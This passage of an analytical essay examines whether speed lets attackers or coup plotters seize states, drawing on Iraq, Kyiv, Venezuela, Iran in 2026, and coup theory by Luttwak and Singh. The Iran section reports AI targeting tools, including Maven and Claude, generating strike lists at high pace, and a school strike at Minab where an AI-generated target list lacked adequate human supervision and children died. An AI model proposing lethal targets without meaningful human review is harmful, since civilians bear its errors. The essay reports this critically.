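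Saddam Hussein lost power in 2003, when American forces took central Baghdad about three weeks after crossing the border. Many officials credited the low losses to the speed of the advance, along with precise weapons and better information. Biddle later tested that explanation in a study for which he and other US Army researchers collected 176 interviews with participants on both sides. He concluded that Iraqi weaknesses, as well as American strengths, may have been necessary for a victory with so few losses.

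Many Iraqi units had begun to dissolve before the Americans reached them. In one battalion of 520 men, 90 deserted before the bombing started, and only 150 were left when the commander surrendered. He had shown his officers a plan for surrender before the air war began. The speed of the American advance cannot have caused this earlier loss of morale. Speed may even have restored some Iraqi morale at Nasiriyah, where an American maintenance company took a wrong turn and drove into an ambush. The hurried advance probably contributed to the mistake, and there are signs that Iraqi soldiers who had meant to desert were encouraged by the ambush and stayed to fight.

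Biddle found that Iraq's oil wells and bridges survived mostly because the Iraqis chose not to destroy them, although the speed of the advance also got credit. A soldier can set off a properly wired charge in seconds, faster than any army could arrive to stop it. The advance also did not completely blind the Iraqi command. Observers in civilian clothes counted American vehicles, couriers carried the reports, and parts of four Republican Guard divisions moved across the line of advance. Speed may still have helped, but the Iraqi army was so weak that it was an easy opponent to use speed against.

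A paralysed government helps an invader during the invasion but becomes a serious problem immediately afterwards. In 2003 the collapse of the Iraqi state went further than Washington wanted. The occupation authority purged members of Saddam's Baath party from government, and Brookings' *Just one head of the hydra?* (2026) blames the purge for a loss of administrative experience and for paralysis in the new state. Thousands of Western administrators and advisers, backed by 160,000 American soldiers, could not make up for the loss, and an insurgency lasted for years.

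### Kyiv, 2022

Russia's attack on Kyiv depended on speed more openly than the other campaigns did. In *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues studied the plan with access to Ukrainian military data. They report that Moscow expected the invasion to take ten days and hoped to annex the country by August. Troops would rush the capital while Russia's security services took over the Ukrainian government. A second RUSI report, on Russia's unconventional operations, adds that planners counted on recruited agents inside Ukrainian institutions and had sorted the population by how likely each group was to resist or collaborate.

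Russia's attack on Kyiv in 2022 surprised Ukrainian commanders, who expected the main blow in the east. North of the city, the Russians outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one. On the morning of 24 February, the first day, helicopters landed paratroops at Hostomel airfield, just outside Kyiv. A small garrison resisted, and Ukrainian artillery made the runway too dangerous for the transport aircraft bringing reinforcements. The armoured columns ran late and jammed the roads. Russia gave up trying to take Kyiv at the end of March, and Volodymyr Zelensky's government never lost control of the capital.

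The secrecy that produced the surprise also hurt the attackers. Many Russian units learned only hours beforehand that they were going to war, so their officers had little time to study the route or prepare for a fight. RUSI's researchers found no sign of an alternative plan in case the quick seizure failed. The faster side therefore entered the battle understanding the situation less well than the defenders did, and it soon lost its early tempo.

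RUSI also describes local resistance that did not wait for orders. In Sumy, a city near the Russian border with hardly any regular troops, residents collected rifles and attacked passing columns. Someone who wants to block the road beside their home can act almost at once, and little that happens in the capital would make the effort pointless. In the staleness formula, L is short and p is close to zero.

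Local fighters helped to slow the Russians down, but they were only part of the defence. The regular army used the time they gained, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues say massed fire from two artillery brigades did most to stop the attack on Kyiv. That fire required ammunition, trained crews and a working command. Ukraine had also moved many of its aircraft and air-defence units shortly before the invasion.

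### Venezuela, 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces used 150 aircraft to seize President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in a single night, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Maduro's Capture and Venezuela's Uncertain Future* (2026). Aircraft struck targets across the capital while special forces took Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, to a ship offshore. Two days later both pleaded not guilty in a New York court. Any response by the Venezuelan armed forces came too late to prevent the capture, as premise 1 would predict.

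The rest of the state carried on. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took the oath as interim president with the support of the senior military, and Brookings judged that 99% of the regime was still in power. The former US envoy Elliott Abrams told the Council on Foreign Relations that the regime "will—sadly—still run the country", and so far it has. Venezuelan law called for an election within thirty days. Almost ten months later, Rodríguez was promising one under pressure from the opposition leader María Corina Machado (La República, *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión*, 2026). *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date* (Martinez, 2026) reported that Rodríguez had set no date. She was still acting president in mid-November, when *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (Mann, 2026) covered her plans.

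Washington may not have wanted much more. President Trump preferred to deal with Rodríguez rather than Machado, and within days his energy secretary said the United States would oversee sales of Venezuelan oil indefinitely. By that standard the raid probably succeeded. But American influence over the new government depended on a naval blockade and the threat of another attack, which both had to continue after the helicopters left. The raid removed one man, and anyone hoping to take over a state in this way would still have to win over or replace the ministers, generals and local officials who had served its leader.

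### Iran, 2026

The war on Iran is the closest thing so far to a trial of hyperwar, although people still approved the strikes. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days (The Washington Institute, *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, 2026). O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they reached 13,000 in one month.

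Much of this speed came from the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. Officers can ask Maven for a list of, for example, missile batteries ranked by importance. It then suggests which unit should attack, from what direction and with which weapon. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, provided further analysis. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, stated premise 1 almost word for word when he said such tools helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

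Israel took on the task of killing Iran's leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* describes software that searched data from hacked street cameras, payment systems and internet hubs for clues to the leaders' movements. When Israeli intelligence learned that a meeting planned for the evening of 28 February had moved to the morning, the attackers moved up the opening strike too. The strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the defence minister, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and other senior officers. By Israel's count, its forces killed more than 250 other senior officials over roughly the next month.

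Iranian missile fire fell sharply. Cooper was reporting fewer attacks by 9 March, when The Soufan Center published *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026), and *Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026) cites analysts who saw coordinated salvos give way to sporadic launches. Cooper later said the campaign had met its military objectives in under forty days by weakening Iran's ability to strike beyond its borders. Broken command could explain the drop, as Boyd's theory would suggest. Iran had about 2,500 missiles at the start by Israel's estimate, and the drop could also reflect the loss of missiles and launchers, or a decision to save what remained for a long war.

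The state survived. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, despite being badly injured in the opening strike. Israel bombed the building where it expected clerics to meet to choose the new leader, but they were meeting online. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the regime was battered but resilient. More militant subordinates often replaced the dead. The hoped-for street protests did not appear while the bombing continued and people feared a crackdown.

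A ceasefire took hold in April, but by June the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes again (Raufoglu, *Tehran Claims Hormuz Closure After US And Iran Exchange Strikes*). A further agreement failed in July (ABC News, *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down*, 2026). By August, the war was a standoff over the Strait of Hormuz, according to MacCammon (*The Iran peace deal expires*, 2026). Al-Shalchi and Myre found that after six months of war, Iran's government was taking a harder line than before (*After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*, 2026). It was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November, according to O'Connor.

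By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". Software that proposes targets in minutes is of limited use once no worthwhile targets remain. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

Another explanation for Iran's survival has little to do with speed. Arquilla points out in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that bombing has rarely won a war without help on the ground. American aircraft flattened North Korean cities and dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than had fallen on Nazi Germany, without winning either war. In 2001 the Taliban held out through weeks of strategic bombing and fell only when the aircraft began supporting local fighters and American special forces. No army was advancing on Tehran in 2026, so even if the bombing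 had paralysed the government, nobody would have been in position to replace it.

### Mosaic defence

Iran had prepared for the loss of its leaders since 2005. General Mohammad Ali Jafari of the Revolutionary Guards drew up a system called mosaic defence, partly in response to the American invasion of Iraq. According to Mohan, a retired Indian air vice-marshal, it divides the Guards into 31 provincial commands. Each has its own intelligence service, missiles, drones and supplies, and can call up local men from the Basij militia. Its commander has advance authority to act on general instructions if contact with Tehran fails. Senior posts also have several named successors, so a strike that kills a general and two deputies should still leave someone in charge.

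The design challenges the first step of the argument from speed. Under central command, a missile unit has to report to Tehran and wait for an order, which an enemy can delay or prevent by bombing headquarters. A provincial commander who already has instructions to fire at certain bases can act without reporting or waiting. The instructions may be crude, but further bombing in Tehran does little to make them outdated.

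In June 2025 Israel had tried a similar attack, killing many senior commanders in the first two days of a twelve-day war. Iran fired back on the first night and kept firing until minutes before the fighting stopped, but Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) concludes that the killings left posts empty, caused chaos in the chain of command and contributed to weaker, less coordinated salvos. Iran fully implemented its dispersed system only in 2026, when it kept operating on several fronts after losing even more senior people.

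The comparison is useful because the wars were only eight months apart and involved the same country and one of the same attackers. It suggests that the harm done by decapitation depends on how the victim has organised itself. But Iran was taken by surprise in June, whereas in February it could watch American forces gather for weeks. This gave it time to prepare units and issue instructions, so the warning may explain its better performance as much as the command system does.

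Dispersal had drawbacks. Some Iranian strikes reached Oman and Turkey, and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi blamed units that the government could not contact. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center called the model a "double-edged sword". A government that cannot reach its units will also struggle to make them keep a ceasefire. Iranian officials also have good reason to exaggerate the system's success. Mohan found no strong public evidence that Iran had tested all 31 commands together before the war, and the commands had limited missile stocks.

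Iranian planners may also have drawn too simple a lesson from Iraq. In Mohan's account, they concluded that Saddam's army fell in about 26 days because everything depended on Baghdad. Biddle's interviews suggest that many Iraqi soldiers had no wish to fight, with or without orders. Giving these soldiers more freedom would have made it easier for them to go home. A dispersed system survives the loss of its centre only if the people at lower levels want to carry on.

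### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Arquilla puts the deaths at 150 and O'Connor at 156, both including 120 children, while Klare puts them at more than 170, most of them children. The site had once belonged to a military base. According to a preliminary American assessment that Klare reports, intelligence maps did not show its conversion to a school, and the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

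It is unclear how much AI was to blame. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was probably not the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". Later press reports, which O'Connor summarises, mention old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

Arquilla blames the pace. At an average of about 500 targets a day, each would get just under three minutes of attention if officers considered them one after another, or nearly an hour if twenty teams worked at once. The average therefore cannot show how long anyone looked at Minab, or whether more time would have led someone to check a recent satellite image.

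The strike shows that a force can act very quickly on information that is about ten years old. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI copying existing practice can speed up the error. The number of strikes also matters. At a purely illustrative error rate of one target in a thousand, a campaign of 13,000 strikes would include 13 such mistakes. Fewer strikes would mean fewer mistakes, and more time to discover what caused the first before the next.

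### Few cases and mixed causes

Set side by side, these campaigns give little support to the claim that speed is sufficient.

| Campaign | Attacker's pace | What stopped working | Did the attacker's troops stay? | Who governed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1940 | Meuse to the Channel in a week | Coordination of the Allied armies | Yes | Pétain, with Germany occupying much of the country |
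| Iraq, 1991 | Six weeks of bombing, four days on the ground | Air defences and part of the command network | No | Saddam Hussein |
| Iraq, 2003 | Baghdad in three weeks | The army, then the state | Yes | American occupiers, facing an insurgency |
| Kyiv, 2022 | Ten-day plan, abandoned after five weeks | The attackers' own plan | No | Zelensky |
| Venezuela, 2026 | One night | Protection of the president | No | Maduro's vice-president |
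| Iran, 2026 | Over 1,000 targets in a day | Central coordination of missile fire | No | Khamenei's son |

In these six wars, the attackers took over the government only in France and in Iraq in 2003, where their troops stayed. Speed is a poorer guide than occupation, since the quickest operation left almost the whole regime in office. But six wars are too few to establish a rule, and other writers would choose different ones. The sample also leaves out slow campaigns, so it cannot show whether a slower attacker would have done worse.

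Speed is hard to separate from strength. The United States could hit Iran 1,000 times in a day because it had the aircraft, missiles and bases, and a country with all of these has a good chance of winning at a slower pace too. The German defeat of France in 1940 is a better test because the Germans had fewer tanks, but they also had surprise and faced a badly placed defence. The attackers at Kyiv had surprise and outnumbered the defenders locally, but still failed.

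The target counts that armies publish are also a poor measure of tempo. A provincial commander may learn only that the war has started, even after a thousand strikes from a single plan, whereas one strike on a critical bridge could force an entire army to change its plans.

The cases are also not independent. Iran reorganised its forces after watching Iraq fall, so the campaign of 2003 helped shape the result in 2026. A method that works once may work less well against the next opponent, who has had time to study it.

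Simulation could avoid some of these problems. A project on the battle of 73 Easting reconstructed the movements of individual vehicles on a computer, so that analysts could change one condition and rerun the battle. Biddle used this approach to separate the effects of skill and technology, but warned that a simulation lacks the realism of actual events. Analysts could vary tempo in the same way while holding strength constant. However, the result would apply only to tanks in a desert, and would not cover how Pétain, Rodríguez and Iran's provincial commanders decided whether to keep serving, surrender or fight on.

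## What speed does in a coup

Coup plotters start inside the state, unlike the attackers in these wars, and usually control only a small part of its army. Time's *How to Seize a Country*, a review of a handbook on coups, gives two examples. In Ghana in 1966, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew Kwame Nkrumah, and in South Korea in 1961, 3,500 from an army of 600,000 put General Park Chung Hee in power. Forces that small could hardly have beaten the rest of the army, so the outcome depended on the rest not fighting. Edward Luttwak, who wrote the handbook, and the political scientist Naunihal Singh give different explanations for why the rest did not fight, and disagree about why speed matters.

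### Luttwak's case for speed

Luttwak, a military strategist, published the first edition in 1968, when he was an oil consultant in London. He told Jon Baskin in an interview for *The Point* that he had learned about coups from people in Beirut who talked about them nonstop. Quinlivan (1999), who studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria guard against coups, wrote that the book had influenced "nearly everyone's thinking" on the subject.

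In the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, Luttwak (2016) calls a coup a form of politics that requires guns "as an aid to persuasion", and adds that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use the guns much. In the chapter *The Strategy of the Coup d'État*, he says speed matters most after the plotters have come into the open but before they hold the authority of the state. Loyal troops cannot threaten the plotters until they have had time to gather. Many other people are waiting to see who wins, and a delay gives them a reason to reconsider. Speed also hides the plotters' politics. A party leader who does not know what the plotters stand for can hope they will turn out to be allies. If the coup takes too long, people will guess the plotters' politics, and the groups with most to lose will unite against it.

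The inaction Luttwak describes is different from the paralysis Boyd wanted to cause, in which officers cannot act together even if they want to. Luttwak's bystanders may understand the situation well. A senior official who stays at home on the day of a coup has compared the danger of resisting alone with the safety of doing nothing, and has probably judged correctly. For Luttwak, a coup needs no more support than this from such people.

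Luttwak's plotters would also want the state to keep working, because they mean to take over its ministries and police and use them to control the country. For that they need officials who can still understand and carry out orders. The American occupiers of Iraq learned in 2003 how hard it is to govern without such officials.

Only the delay to loyal troops resembles the first premise of the argument from speed, and even that is closer to a fait accompli. A brigade that needs six hours to reach the capital is late but not confused. If the plotters are still struggling for control when it arrives, its original orders still apply. Luttwak expects opposition to fade once the plotters can enforce their rule through the bureaucracy and the security forces. Speed helps them survive until then, but after that they depend on people obeying them.

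### States with no single centre to seize

Luttwak limits his theory to states where few people take part in politics, foreign powers have little influence, and the capital really controls the rest of the country, because he thinks a coup needs these conditions. He writes that power in a developed democracy is "like a free-floating atmosphere", which nobody can seize.

His examples show why speed cannot make up for a poor target. In Budapest in 1956, Hungarian revolutionaries quickly won control of the army, the police and the radio, but the old government's power had rested on Soviet troops under Moscow's orders. In the Congo in the early 1960s, rival forces held most of the provinces, so plotters who took the capital, however quickly, would have gained only a small part of the country.

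Luttwak gives little evidence for the first of his conditions. He makes the sweeping claim that villagers in poor countries experience a coup as something happening "somewhere else, far away". *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) provides a partial test using about 10,800 country-years from 1950 to 2021. On a scale from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy, countries averaged −0.5 in years without a coup attempt, −2.4 in years with a failed one and −4.0 in years with a successful one. After adjustment for other factors, richer and more democratic countries had fewer attempts, but neither wealth nor democracy was clearly related to whether an attempt succeeded.

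The second finding may not count against Luttwak, who expected coups in developed countries to fail except in unusual circumstances. If most would-be plotters in rich democracies see that they would fail and never try, the few who do try will have unusually good chances. The data fit both this explanation and the possibility that democracy gives no protection once a coup has begun.

Luttwak says in the handbook that a coup in Washington would have seized very little in 1800, but that by 1900 the federal government had grown enough for one to bring considerable control. In his 2022 interview with Baskin, he said a coup could not work in the United States, partly because state governors control the National Guard. His main reason was that people would ignore telephone orders from anyone who seized the Oval Office, unless voters had recognisably elected that person. Giving the orders faster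 would not make people obey them. Luttwak's main reason applies much less to a self-coup, because the elected president would be giving the orders.

### Singh's coordination problem

Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) starts from the position of an officer who hears that a coup has begun. The officer wants to be on the winning side, which will be the one that most other officers join. This is a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. The historian Danny Orbach, reviewing the book in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), explains that Singh set this idea against two others. One treats coups as battles, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and the other treats them as elections, which the more popular side wins.

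Singh catalogued 471 coup attempts from around the world between 1950 and 2000 and conducted about 300 hours of interviews with participants. The book combines a game-theory model, a statistical analysis of the attempts and eight case studies, seven from Ghana and one from the Soviet Union. According to Mitchell Sutton's review in *Australian Outlook*, the interviewees in Ghana included bystanders as well as participants.

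Most of the officers interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They said they had considered their own interests and had not wanted to lose their soldiers in a hopeless fight. This would explain why coups usually cause few deaths. Both sides belong to the same army and hope to run the same country, so the side that expects to lose tends to give up or flee. However, an officer looking back may prefer to say that he protected his men than that he hoped for a promotion or hated the president.

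Orbach accepts the general theory but doubts that beliefs matter so little. In the plot of 20 July 1944, both the German conspirators and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow a rebellion while Hitler was alive. The conspirators told other officers that the whole army had joined them, but once it was clear Hitler had survived, nobody believed them. Loyalty to Hitler limited what officers could expect of one another. Orbach also points out that the period Singh studied leaves out the many coups between the world wars, and that Ghana may not be typical.

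Singh's contrast with Luttwak is too sharp in one respect. Luttwak does discuss tactics at length, but his "wait and see" groups are also guessing who will win, and the chain reaction of resistance he describes is a coordination problem, though he doesn't call it that. The real difference is that Luttwak thinks a unit that stays in its barracks helps the plotters, while in the model that Baker and colleagues use it helps the government, because a coup succeeds only if enough people join it.

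Both can be right at different times. If the plotters have taken the capital and nobody nearby is resisting, they gain from every hour the rest of the army does nothing. If they have stalled, everyone can see from the same inaction that support is not coming. Speed matters because it determines which of these situations the rest of the army sees when it starts to pay attention.

### A commander's choice in numbers

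An illustration with invented numbers shows how the coordination problem works. Suppose that backing a coup that fails costs a unit 3, because its officers go to prison, and that opposing a coup that succeeds costs it 1, because they lose their posts. If p is the commander's estimate of the chance of success, backing the coup has an expected cost of 3 × (1 − p) and opposing it has an expected cost of p. Backing is the cheaper choice when

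3(1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.75.

The unit therefore joins only if its commander thinks success is more than 75% likely. In general, if k is what the commander loses by backing a failure and b is what the commander gains by backing a success, the threshold is k/(k + b). Harsher punishment raises the threshold. If k were 9 instead of 3, it would be 90%. Beliefs can lower it, because an officer who hates the government gains more from its fall. If that raised b to 3, with k still at 3, the threshold would be 50%.

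If every commander expects all the others to join, success looks certain and they all join, but if they expect the others to stay out, nobody joins and the coup fails. Both outcomes are stable, and the same army with the same opinions could end up in either.

Baker and colleagues use a standard result from game theory to choose between the two. Suppose each commander has a good but slightly different estimate of how strong the government is. A commander who is exactly undecided thinks any share of the others, from none to all, is equally likely to join. If the coup needs a quarter of the units, the chance that enough will join is 75%, which is just high enough for the commander to take part. If it needs a third, the chance is only 67%, and the commander stays out. On these numbers, coups that need more than a quarter of the army will fail, even if most officers would welcome them. Baker and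 colleagues note that laboratory experiments give this method only limited support, so the one-quarter figure is best treated as an illustration.

Now suppose the plotters announce that they have won. A commander who started at 50% knows that weak plotters would say the same, so the announcement alone changes little. The commander learns more from what follows. Assume that if the coup is going to fail, there is an 80% chance that some respected figure will publicly deny the claim within two hours, and that if it is going to succeed the chance is only 10%. After two hours of silence, the commander's estimate should be

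(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82,

which is above the threshold. Five minutes after the announcement, silence would have meant almost nothing, because nobody would have had time to reply.

Speed therefore helps plotters much more if it prevents a contradiction than if it only gets their message out first. A denial can also undo the effect of the silence. Suppose that just after the two hours a general appears on television and says the government is in control, and that such a statement is four times as likely if the coup is failing as if it is succeeding. The commander's estimate drops from 82% to 53%, far below the 75% the commander needs.

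Plotters can't avoid this by winning units over before the denial comes, because soldiers can change sides within hours. Orbach describes how some who had supported the July 1944 plot began to abandon it that afternoon, after Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive.

### Broadcasts and claims of victory

Singh argues that plotters' broadcasts matter because everyone hears them at once. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), he says that officers have to believe that the coup will succeed and that everyone else believes it too. A public broadcast can create that belief because each listener knows the others are listening. He thinks social media cannot do this. A message on Twitter may reach an officer sooner than a television announcement, but the officer cannot tell who else has seen it or believed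 it. If Singh is right, the faster medium is less useful to plotters, which suggests that knowing what others have heard matters more than hearing it quickly.

Singh also thinks the content of a broadcast is very important. Claiming that almost the whole military already backs the coup gives officers a reason to join it, while explaining the plotters' grievances only gives them a reason to agree. In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, published in The Strategy Bridge, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz mentions Singh's example of Hugo Chávez, whose 1992 coup attempt in Venezuela had wide support but failed, in Singh's view, because the plotters sent a garbled message.

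Rabinowitz finds some of this evidence unconvincing. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the message well enough to discourage senior officers from opposing them, and Singh counts this as a near success for his theory. But the coup ended when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. She also suggests that plotters may get access to a television studio because much of the army already dislikes the government, in which case the broadcast is more a sign of their support than a cause of it.

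The coup attempt in Turkey in July 2016 is the hardest case for the broadcast argument. Soldiers entered the state broadcaster and the private channel CNN Türk, and announced that they had taken power. But they had failed to capture or kill President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who spoke to the country through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that no group can now silence every channel, so a single broadcast can hardly decide whether a coup succeeds. Luttwak agrees that seizing "the radio station" gains plotters little now that even small countries have many stations.

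However, the failure in Turkey fits the coordination theory quite well. The plotters claimed to have taken power, and the president contradicted them where everyone could see him. A king in Spain in 1981, an elected president in Moscow in 1991 and a legislature in South Korea in 2024 also openly defied the people seizing power, and all three attempts failed. Singh's emphasis on controlling the broadcast has dated, though, because a government now has many ways to reply.

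In a similar, more recent case, armed men in military dress said on state television in Benin on 7 December 2025 that they had suspended the constitution and taken control. The government was back in full control a day later, according to *Coup contagion?* (2025). A week earlier, senior officers in Guinea-Bissau had deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló.

### Rank and success

Singh found that coups led by generals succeed most often, those led by middle-ranking officers less often, and those led by junior officers or ordinary soldiers least often. He argues this is because other officers find a general's claim to speak for the army believable, and because generals can spread that claim through the normal chain of command. Generals also have more favours to offer and know more people, so their advantage may not come entirely from what others believe.

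Coups led from outside the top of the military hierarchy sometimes succeed. *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed* (Aslan, 2020) examines four such attempts. Junior officers took power in May 1960, while the attempts of 1962, 1963 and 2016 failed. Aslan finds that the coordination theory explains these differences well.

The effect of rank is also the best indirect evidence about speed. Majors and lieutenant colonels command troops in person and can often move them at short notice. A general usually has to work through these same officers, which takes longer and lets more people know. If speed mattered most, the middle ranks should succeed at least as often as generals, but they succeed less often. This suggests that authority over other officers matters more than speed, though generals might do better still if they moved faster.

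Precautions against coups are harder to interpret. Luttwak's most important safeguard is for a government to keep several separate armed forces, so that none has a monopoly of force. A presidential guard near the palace can cut the government's response lag to minutes. Its presence also makes it harder for plotters to claim that the whole military supports them. Luttwak's South Korean example fits both explanations. The government merged three military security organisations into one, and two years later its commander, Chun Doo Hwan, used it to seize power after President Park's assassination. There was no rival organisation that could respond before Chun took control or contradict his claims.

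### How often coups succeed

About half of recorded coup attempts succeed, although the figure depends on what researchers count. Powell and Thyne compared earlier lists and found that some counted only attempts by the armed forces, while others included those by civilian groups and even mercenaries.

| List | Period | What it counts | Total | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | Attempts | 457 | 227 (50%) |
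| Cline Center data, in Baker and colleagues | 1950–2021 | Country-years with at least one coup event | 839 | 376 (45%) |
| The same data without conspiracies | 1950–2021 | As above | 641 | 376 (59%) |

The last row needs some explanation. To estimate how accurately potential participants can judge a government's strength, Baker and colleagues needed a rough measure of how many people joined each coup, so they treated coups labelled as conspiracies as weak and those labelled as popular as strong. Of the 82 popular coups, 71 succeeded, while none of the 198 conspiracies did. This contrast exaggerates the value of wide support, because the Cline Center uses "conspiracy" for plots that the authorities stopped before anyone carried them out. Such plots could not have succeeded, whatever their support. Without them, the overall success rate rises to 59%, and popular coups still succeeded more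 often than the others, at 87% compared with 55%.

The lists are also growing. The University of Illinois's Cline Center (2020) added 94 events to its data in January 2025 and another 67 in February 2026. It found 47 of those 67 in Colpus, a list by the political scientists John Chin, David Carter and Joseph Wright. Researchers are more likely to overlook an obscure failure than a change of government, so the true success rate is probably a little lower than the rate in the older lists.

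A success rate near one-half can result from plotters' choice of when to act rather than from chance. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that plotters go ahead as soon as their prospects justify the risk. If they value winning about as much as they fear losing, they act once their chance of success reaches 50%. On this view, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters accept and is a poor measure of how strong governments are. This would explain why the rate has stayed much the same while attempts have become rarer.

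### Whether faster attempts do better

No published study appears to isolate the effect of speed on whether a coup succeeds. The main lists of coups record each attempt's date and result, but seldom the number of hours between steps. According to Time's review of Luttwak, the average coup takes about 13 hours once it has begun, but the review does not compare successful attempts with failed ones.

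Comparing how long failed and successful coups last would be misleading. Some attempts end within an hour because guards arrest the plotters at the first building, while some successful ones take days because the plotters have to negotiate with one garrison after another. Failed coups could therefore be shorter on average without slowness having helped the successful ones. A better measure would be the time from the first troop movement to a fixed point, such as control of the capital. Even then, plotters with many friends in the army would reach that point sooner because they faced less resistance.

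A fair test of whether speed helps would need coup attempts in which something unrelated to the plotters' support, such as bad weather or a broken-down vehicle, changed the pace. Historians could look for such cases, but there may be too few for a reliable answer. It remains plausible that speed helps, but its effect has not been measured.

The stronger claim, that speed is sufficient, is easier to test. In Tokyo on 26 February 1936, junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers killed several political and military leaders and occupied much of the city centre. Orbach describes the army's senior leadership as divided at first, with the coup's supporters in the better position. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the rebellion down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. The generals took three days to carry out the order because they wanted to avoid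 fighting in central Tokyo. The rebels had acted faster throughout the first day, but the delay did not weaken the emperor's order. As officers learned what he wanted, the rebels lost their remaining allies.

Capozza's argument also limits what better data on success rates could show. If greater speed raised the chance of success for any given level of support, plotters who knew this would stop recruiting earlier, once their chances justified the risk, and act with less support than before. The success rate could then stay near one-half while the number of attempts rose, so a study of success rates alone would miss the effect of speed.

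## How courts, legislatures and publics differ from an enemy command

The Japanese emperor's order to put down the Tokyo rebellion was still worth obeying three days later, but the French counterattack at Sedan was out of date by the next morning. Premise 3 of the argument from speed is that the checks on a ruler are an opponent in the same sense as an army. If so, court rulings and parliamentary votes should become out of date as the counterattack did.

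Four features made the French army vulnerable in 1940. It had a single chain of command, so mistakes at the top reached every unit. It had to respond before the Germans moved again, and each response had to fit the position the Germans held by the time it took effect. It could not stop functioning for a week and then resume, because by then it would have lost too many men and too much ground. An army can loosen its chain of command, as Iran's provincial commands show, but however it is organised, it must still defend a river crossing when the enemy attacks.

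### Checks without a headquarters

Nobody commands all the checks on a ruler. A judge can hear a case without asking the legislature, and a trade union can call a strike without asking the judge. In March 1920 irregular troops occupied Berlin to put the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp in power. The elected ministers fled and the regular army stayed neutral, so by Warden's reasoning the state had lost its centre. But according to *The Anti-Coup*, by Gene Sharp and Bruce Jenkins, a general strike paralysed the city, civil servants refused to cooperate, and qualified people turned down posts in Kapp's cabinet. The central bank would not release state funds because Kapp's name was not on its list of approved signatories. Kapp fled to Sweden within a week.

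The ministers called for resistance after their escape, so the central government could still communicate to some extent. But a proclamation calling for the general strike went out under their names without their official approval, and the bank didn't need a proclamation at all. Its officials had a list that predated the coup, and Kapp's troops couldn't change the names on it through their actions in the streets.

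Separate checks are hard to defeat through speed because plotters must disable every one. Suppose that ten bodies could each stop a seizure of power, and that acting fast gives the plotters a 90% chance of disabling any one of them. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of disabling all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Real checks are less independent than that, and few can stop a seizure alone. One party may control the presidency, the legislature and the appointment of judges, or the same fear may keep everyone at home. If a single cause keeps all ten from acting, the plotters' chance stays at 90%. A ruler therefore probably gains more from exploiting what the checks have in common, such as loyalty to one party, than from moving a little faster against each.

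### Rulings against a fixed baseline

A court usually judges an act by the law in force when the act took place, and the ruler's later actions do not change that comparison. In 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, advised the Queen to suspend Parliament for five weeks. The suspension began on 10 September. Two weeks later the Supreme Court held that the advice was unlawful and the suspension void, and members returned the next day. The ruling would have been just as useful however quickly Johnson's government had announced new policies in the meantime.

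In the formula for stale responses, p is the probability that each new act spoils the response, and it is low when the baseline is fixed. Suppose a ruler takes 30 further acts while a case is under way, and each has a 2% chance of making the eventual order pointless. The chance that the order is still useful is 0.98^30, or about 55%. If p were 0.5, as for the division in the earlier example, it would be about one in a billion.

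| Probability that each act spoils the order | After 30 acts | After 60 acts | After 120 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost zero | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 0.02 | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 0.002 | 94% | 89% | 79% |

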